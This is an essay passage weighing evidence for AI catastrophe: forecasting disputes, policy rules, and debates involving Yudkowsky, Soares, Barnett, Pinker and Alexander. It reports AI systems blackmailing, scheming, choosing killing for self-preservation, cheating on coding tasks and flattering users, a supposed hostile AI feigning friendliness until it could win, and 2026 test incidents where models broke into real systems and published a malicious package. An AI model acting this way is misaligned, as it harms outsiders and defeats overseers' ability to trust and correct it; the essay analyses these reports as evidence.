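A forecaster who gives a probability of human extinction from AI needs some basis for it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases. Nobody has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and have a physical model relating size to frequency. Nobody has such a model for technological progress or for losing control of an AI system. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more. The participants spent months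 trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the other to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better. They add that people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks, which could push the estimates up. Bias could also push them down, since many people who know AI systems best have a financial stake in them.

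*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how sensitive such estimates are even without bias. In its original model, humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works: AI stops improving for technical reasons, people ban the research, the AI has harmless goals, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25 per cent. But some ways of detecting dangerous AI rely on safe AI, and others amount to a ban, so they can't help once those safeguards have failed. Allowing for this raises the figure to about 10.4 per cent. Adding four unknown safeguards to the original model instead, each with an even chance of working, lowers it to 0.39 per cent. With the costs in the earlier example, a 10.4 per cent chance of doom would justify acting now, but a 0.39 per cent chance would not.

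This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a law on a forecast. But a government with no reliable probability still has to choose what to do, and doing nothing is sensible only if the danger is unlikely enough or the remedy burdensome enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a private company may act on a hunch, but a state that restricts people's freedom needs legitimacy, so it owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. They consider every way they know of justifying an estimate and explain why each one fails, so they aren't demanding one particular proof.

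Early rules can also do harm. In the 1960s a federal law requiring a weak warning label on cigarettes pre-empted stronger state laws. Grossi suggests that reactor accidents led governments to cut nuclear research, which left the world with older and less safe reactors. A failed attempt to stop AI could similarly leave people with outdated methods for controlling powerful systems that someone built anyway. This is only a possibility, and it is a much stronger argument against bans than against reporting rules.

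### What would justify action

Casper and colleagues require no proof of any particular danger for process rules, but would want a careful comparison of costs and benefits for substantive ones. Bommasani and colleagues would accept well-grounded predictions of harm, but advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people already face from technologies such as search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor would want past data on similar events or a reliable model before a government used an extinction probability to justify costly restrictions. Their objection doesn't apply to rules that would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were negligible, which probably include many reporting rules. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

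Restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to agree on. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after its release, which favours acting early. But a restriction would immediately deprive researchers and small companies of something useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could justify that to them by pointing to a speculative risk. Both considerations are sound, but weighing them requires estimating how likely the harm is, and the two sides disagree about that.

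## Demands for evidence of AI catastrophe

The shortest of Yudkowsky's 2010 appendices is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can. He thinks it "generally insane" to demand to see a finished AGI before agreeing that anyone should work on making it safe. He admits that this case isn't exactly analogous to cryonics or nanotechnology, but he still counts it as a demand for particular proof and leaves the reader to work out the details.

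Most of the exercise is easy. Suppose the claim in dispute is that AGI would be dangerous unless people worked out beforehand how to make it safe. In 2010 nobody knew how to build one, so there would have been no AGI to inspect whether or not the claim was true:

$$P(\neg\text{AGI} \mid \text{Dangerous}) \approx P(\neg\text{AGI} \mid \neg\text{Dangerous}) \approx 1$$

The absence of an AGI had a likelihood ratio of 1, like the absence of a video of human evolution, because it was equally likely whether or not AGI would prove catastrophic. Waiting for an AGI as proof could also be dangerous. Safety research takes years, and if an AGI did its damage soon after someone switched it on, the people who had waited would have no time to do that research.

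The analogy fails in at least two ways. Reviving a frozen patient would prove that cryonics works, but building an AGI would prove only that AGI is possible, and a harmless AGI would count against the need for safety work. The appendix also argues only that the problem is worth "anyone's time", which in 2010 meant paying a few researchers. Yudkowsky now wants an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until people know how to make it safe, and that demand requires much stronger evidence.

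A month after the appendices, in *Undiscriminating Skepticism*, Yudkowsky discusses people who classed AI with homeopathy because nobody had demonstrated it. He points out that homeopathy conflicts with known physics, whereas nothing scientists know about neurons suggests that a thinking machine is impossible. And if homeopathy worked, double-blind trials could show it now, so the lack of such results is strong evidence against it. He calls the lack of a thinking machine in 2010 "only weak evidence of absence", which concedes slightly more than he did about the video. The concession seems right, because researchers had been trying to build AI since the 1950s and might have succeeded if it had been easy.

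Hardly anyone now doubts that capable AI is possible, and most of the argument has moved to whether a much more capable AI would kill people. People can use current AI every day without learning the answer to that question.

### What critics ask for

Critics of the case for AI catastrophe (human extinction or a lasting loss of control caused by AI) mean different things when they ask for evidence.

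| What the critic wants | Could defenders supply it now, if they were right? |
|---|---|
| An actual catastrophe, or an existing hostile superintelligence | No |
| Precursor evidence, meaning behaviour of present AI systems that bears on what more powerful ones would do | Probably, but the two sides disagree about how much present behaviour reveals |
| Predictions made in advance | Yes, if their theory implies anything about the years before the catastrophe |
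| Research that has survived outside scrutiny | Yes, about present systems |

The only proof that is plainly unobtainable is the catastrophe itself. The members of Congress who told Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of models causing mass casualties came close to asking for that proof, if they meant that no model had yet killed large numbers of people. If they meant that nobody had shown a model could help do so, they were asking for something researchers can test.

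*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, asks for research that has survived scrutiny. In a clarification from January 2026, its author says that a result doesn't need prior journal review but should "withstand wider scrutiny and replication". The group METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and the author would like other researchers to repeat this work with better methods, which they could do.

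The post also calls it a fallacy to use a study of one thing as evidence for another, such as inferring AGI from progress on programming tasks. This is a sensible warning against careless extrapolation. Applied strictly, though, it would mean that no study of present systems could count as evidence about future ones, and only the future systems themselves could provide it. A reasonable request for replicated research would then become a demand for particular proof.

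One commenter objected that doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and that nobody can make it with rigorous evidence either. The author answered that money for AI safety could go instead to a cause with proven benefits. The commenter replied that rigorous evidence for global health programmes doesn't make the comparison with AI safety rigorous, because the comparison is as uncertain as the estimate for AI safety. The commenter is right, but that uncertainty is no reason to think AI safety is the better use of the money.

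### Unfalsifiable stories of doom

The most developed complaint about missing evidence is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. It replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares the same year. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training methods like today's would give AIs preferences very different from ours, and that sufficiently powerful AIs would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to natural selection, which shaped humans to pass on their genes but gave them other preferences, such as a liking for ice cream.

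Barnett and colleagues don't ask for a hostile superintelligence. They write that this "would be unreasonable". They want a theory with evidence behind it that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and they say the book doesn't have one. The nearest thing they find is a list of six lines of evidence in the book's online appendix:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages.
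- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a scenario that the AI company Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that these six behaviours are what one would expect if AIs have alien drives, but not if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are distinctly human, noting that Hitler was human. They think a "human drives" theory fits the list better, and add that such behaviour is rare in both AIs and people.

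Their reading weakens the case for alien drives, but it doesn't reverse it as they claim. Language models learn from human writing, so their misbehaviour would probably look human whether the drives behind it were human or alien. The likelihood ratio between the two must therefore be close to 1 for most of the list. The "human drives" theory is also rather hard to refute, since people have done almost everything. A LessWrong commenter offered GPT-4o's preoccupation with spirals as something human motives don't explain, and this is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares than MechaHitler. The list does count against the idea that making AIs nice is easy. Human drives also wouldn't make a superintelligence safe because, as an EA Forum commenter noted, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

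### Whether the complaint is logically rude

When another user reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the EA Forum, a commenter called David replied that Yudkowsky had anticipated people who accept only empirical evidence, and linked to the wiki entry on logical rudeness. Someone asked what other evidence the essay neglected. In reply, David quoted three passages where Barnett and colleagues complain of a lack of empirical research.

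The charge of logical rudeness mostly fails, even if the essay's theory is wrong, because Barnett and colleagues decline to ask for the unobtainable proof and address both the evidence on the list and the theoretical argument. They say that natural selection can influence a brain only through the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They therefore expect training to shape an AI's motives much more predictably, just as a child brought up to think lending at interest is immoral will usually grow up thinking so. A commenter replied that developers control all those connections through a simple scoring rule and update procedure, which would easily fit into DNA.

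David's charge is stronger against the essay's last section, where Barnett and colleagues compare the book to theology and warn against discussing its theoretical arguments at length while ignoring the lack of evidence. Another commenter objected, more convincingly, that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, in which case "there's no empirical evidence" doesn't answer an argument that it will appear later. If that is right, readers have to judge the theoretical argument on its merits, and Barnett and colleagues spend only a few paragraphs on it.

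### Do both sides share the fault?

Barnett had made a similar complaint on LessWrong in 2024 about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Several people there seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused AI development, while Barnett put it below 20 per cent. He complained that they rarely predicted anything distinctive about the years before doom. Yudkowsky replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the route to it, and Barnett called this reply a "cop-out".

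Other commenters defended the answer with examples. A person playing against the chess program Stockfish can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, although no one can say when. Barnett replied that chemists have strong reasons to expect a reaction to settle into a particular state, and that nobody has given comparable reasons about AGI. The chess example also assumes that humanity and AI are opponents in a game that one of them must lose. Another commenter observed that people who can forecast an endpoint can usually forecast something that will happen before it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand.

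Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, objected to the word "unfalsifiable." He thinks falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will be powerful but harmless" predict the same observations until it is too late, neither can be tested against the other, and Barnett's view is no more falsifiable than MIRI's. In that case, Kokotajlo thinks Barnett should say that he finds doom improbable to begin with and has seen nothing to change his mind.

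Martin Randall disagreed, arguing that a theory that allows the sky to be any colour is defective whatever its rival predicts, because it rules nothing out. A theory that the sky is green does rule something out, and so does a theory that it isn't. "Falsifiable" usually means that a theory rules something out in this way. Kokotajlo replied that scientists seldom refute a theory outright, and that evidence usually shifts belief from one theory to another gradually.

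Kokotajlo seems right about the evidence. If two theories give every observation the same probability, every likelihood ratio is 1, so neither side can blame the other for the stalemate or get its confidence from those observations. Someone who says 80 per cent needs other reasons. So does the EA Forum commenter who gave less than a 0.001 per cent chance, admittedly a guess, that one person or AI would come to have more power than everyone else combined within ten years. Randall's point matters if defenders of the doom theory would have accepted any behaviour by present AIs as consistent with it. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of this.

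A pessimist can at least meet the demand for predictions. Kokotajlo thought an outcome about as bad as extinction was more likely than not. Barnett told him he wouldn't call those views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had published detailed predictions about the next several years.

### Friendly behaviour as weak evidence

Millions of people use AI systems every day without catching them plotting murder, and Barnett and colleagues count this as evidence against predictions of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its developers kept training it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The suspicion could be true, and one could even say that most possible reasons for sharing cookies aren't generous,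 but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

The comparison is unfair in one respect. We already know that very few office workers are poisoners, and nobody selected this one for bringing cookies. If the company fired everyone who didn't, bringing cookies would be much weaker evidence of generosity, but it still wouldn't be evidence of poisoning. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that friendly behaviour barely changes the odds, but they need another argument that the odds are high.

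They also have to apply the same rule to good and bad behaviour. Suppose that researchers who look hard for misbehaviour have a 90 per cent chance of finding it if AIs have alien drives, and a 60 per cent chance if they don't. Finding misbehaviour then multiplies the odds of alien drives by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while finding none multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. With these invented figures, anyone who cites the six lines of evidence must accept that a clean record would have been stronger evidence against alien drives than misbehaviour is for them. If they would have dismissed a clean record as an effect of training, they can't treat misbehaviour as strong evidence.

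Defenders could argue that a clean record might not show that AIs are safe, because an AI too weak to defeat humanity would gain nothing by revealing hostile aims. A hostile AI might therefore behave like a friendly one until it could win. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a sharp line between AIs that could defeat humanity and AIs that couldn't. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only on the weaker AIs, and that the ideas must then work the first time on the stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. If AIs spend years at a similar level of power, hostile ones should sometimes act on their aims and fail, and developers could learn from those failures. On this view, a long clean record would be good evidence of safety.

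### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

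This is precursor evidence from real systems rather than an invented scenario. It supports part of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, since the models harmed outsiders as a side effect of pursuing a goal, which required no malice. It is only weak evidence of alien drives, because the testers had set the models to break into computers and the models did that in the wrong place. The lack of concealment is slightly more likely if the models were reckless than if they were hiding a long-term plan. Barnett and colleagues could also point out that Anthropic noticed the problem and could now work on it, which is how they expect developers to make AI safer.

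In Claire Lehmann's *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He wants the public to concentrate on obvious, near-term risks, including cybersecurity, and he distinguishes chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but not bite, from AI agents. The break-ins fit that worry well. They aren't evidence for the uprising he ridicules, because nothing in Anthropic's account involves resentment. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that kind of uprising, so ridiculing it doesn't address their argument.

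### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers debates with an audience vote a spectator sport. He called most doom scenarios preposterous and said that any bet between them should be on "verifiable predictions". Alexander could meet this demand for advance predictions.

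*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) applied the same standard to Pinker. Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. The AI critic Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. In a 2022 debate, Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker again doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

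This is a fair use of Pinker's record. The record is good evidence that he underestimated how capable AI would become, and Alexander's prediction could have failed. But neither tests whether a more capable AI would harm anyone. Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to become very powerful, so the same successes don't favour Alexander over them.

Pinker's long reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), discusses AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027 was only six weeks away and that the scenario's authors had called it their most likely year. But they meant the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030. An uneventful 2027 would count against their timetable without showing that AI is safe.

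Pinker also notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three without giving a date. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complains that Anthropic's head of alignment science had no data behind an estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade. Neither complaint requires an extinction as evidence. A deadline would help only a little. If one forecaster gave a 25 per cent chance of extinction by 2050 and another gave 1 per cent, humanity's survival until then would favour the second by only 0.99 to 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1.

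Betting on extinction is difficult because someone who correctly predicts it can't collect. To get round this, a commenter under the EA Forum repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues suggested that a sceptic pay $1,000 now and the pessimist return $2,000 in 2035, adjusted for interest, if the world is still more or less normal. The sceptic they were negotiating with liked the idea but worried about not being repaid. Such a bet would test whether AI transforms the world by 2035, but not whether the transformation is a catastrophe, because the pessimist expected money to be worthless afterwards whether everyone was dead or everyone was rich.
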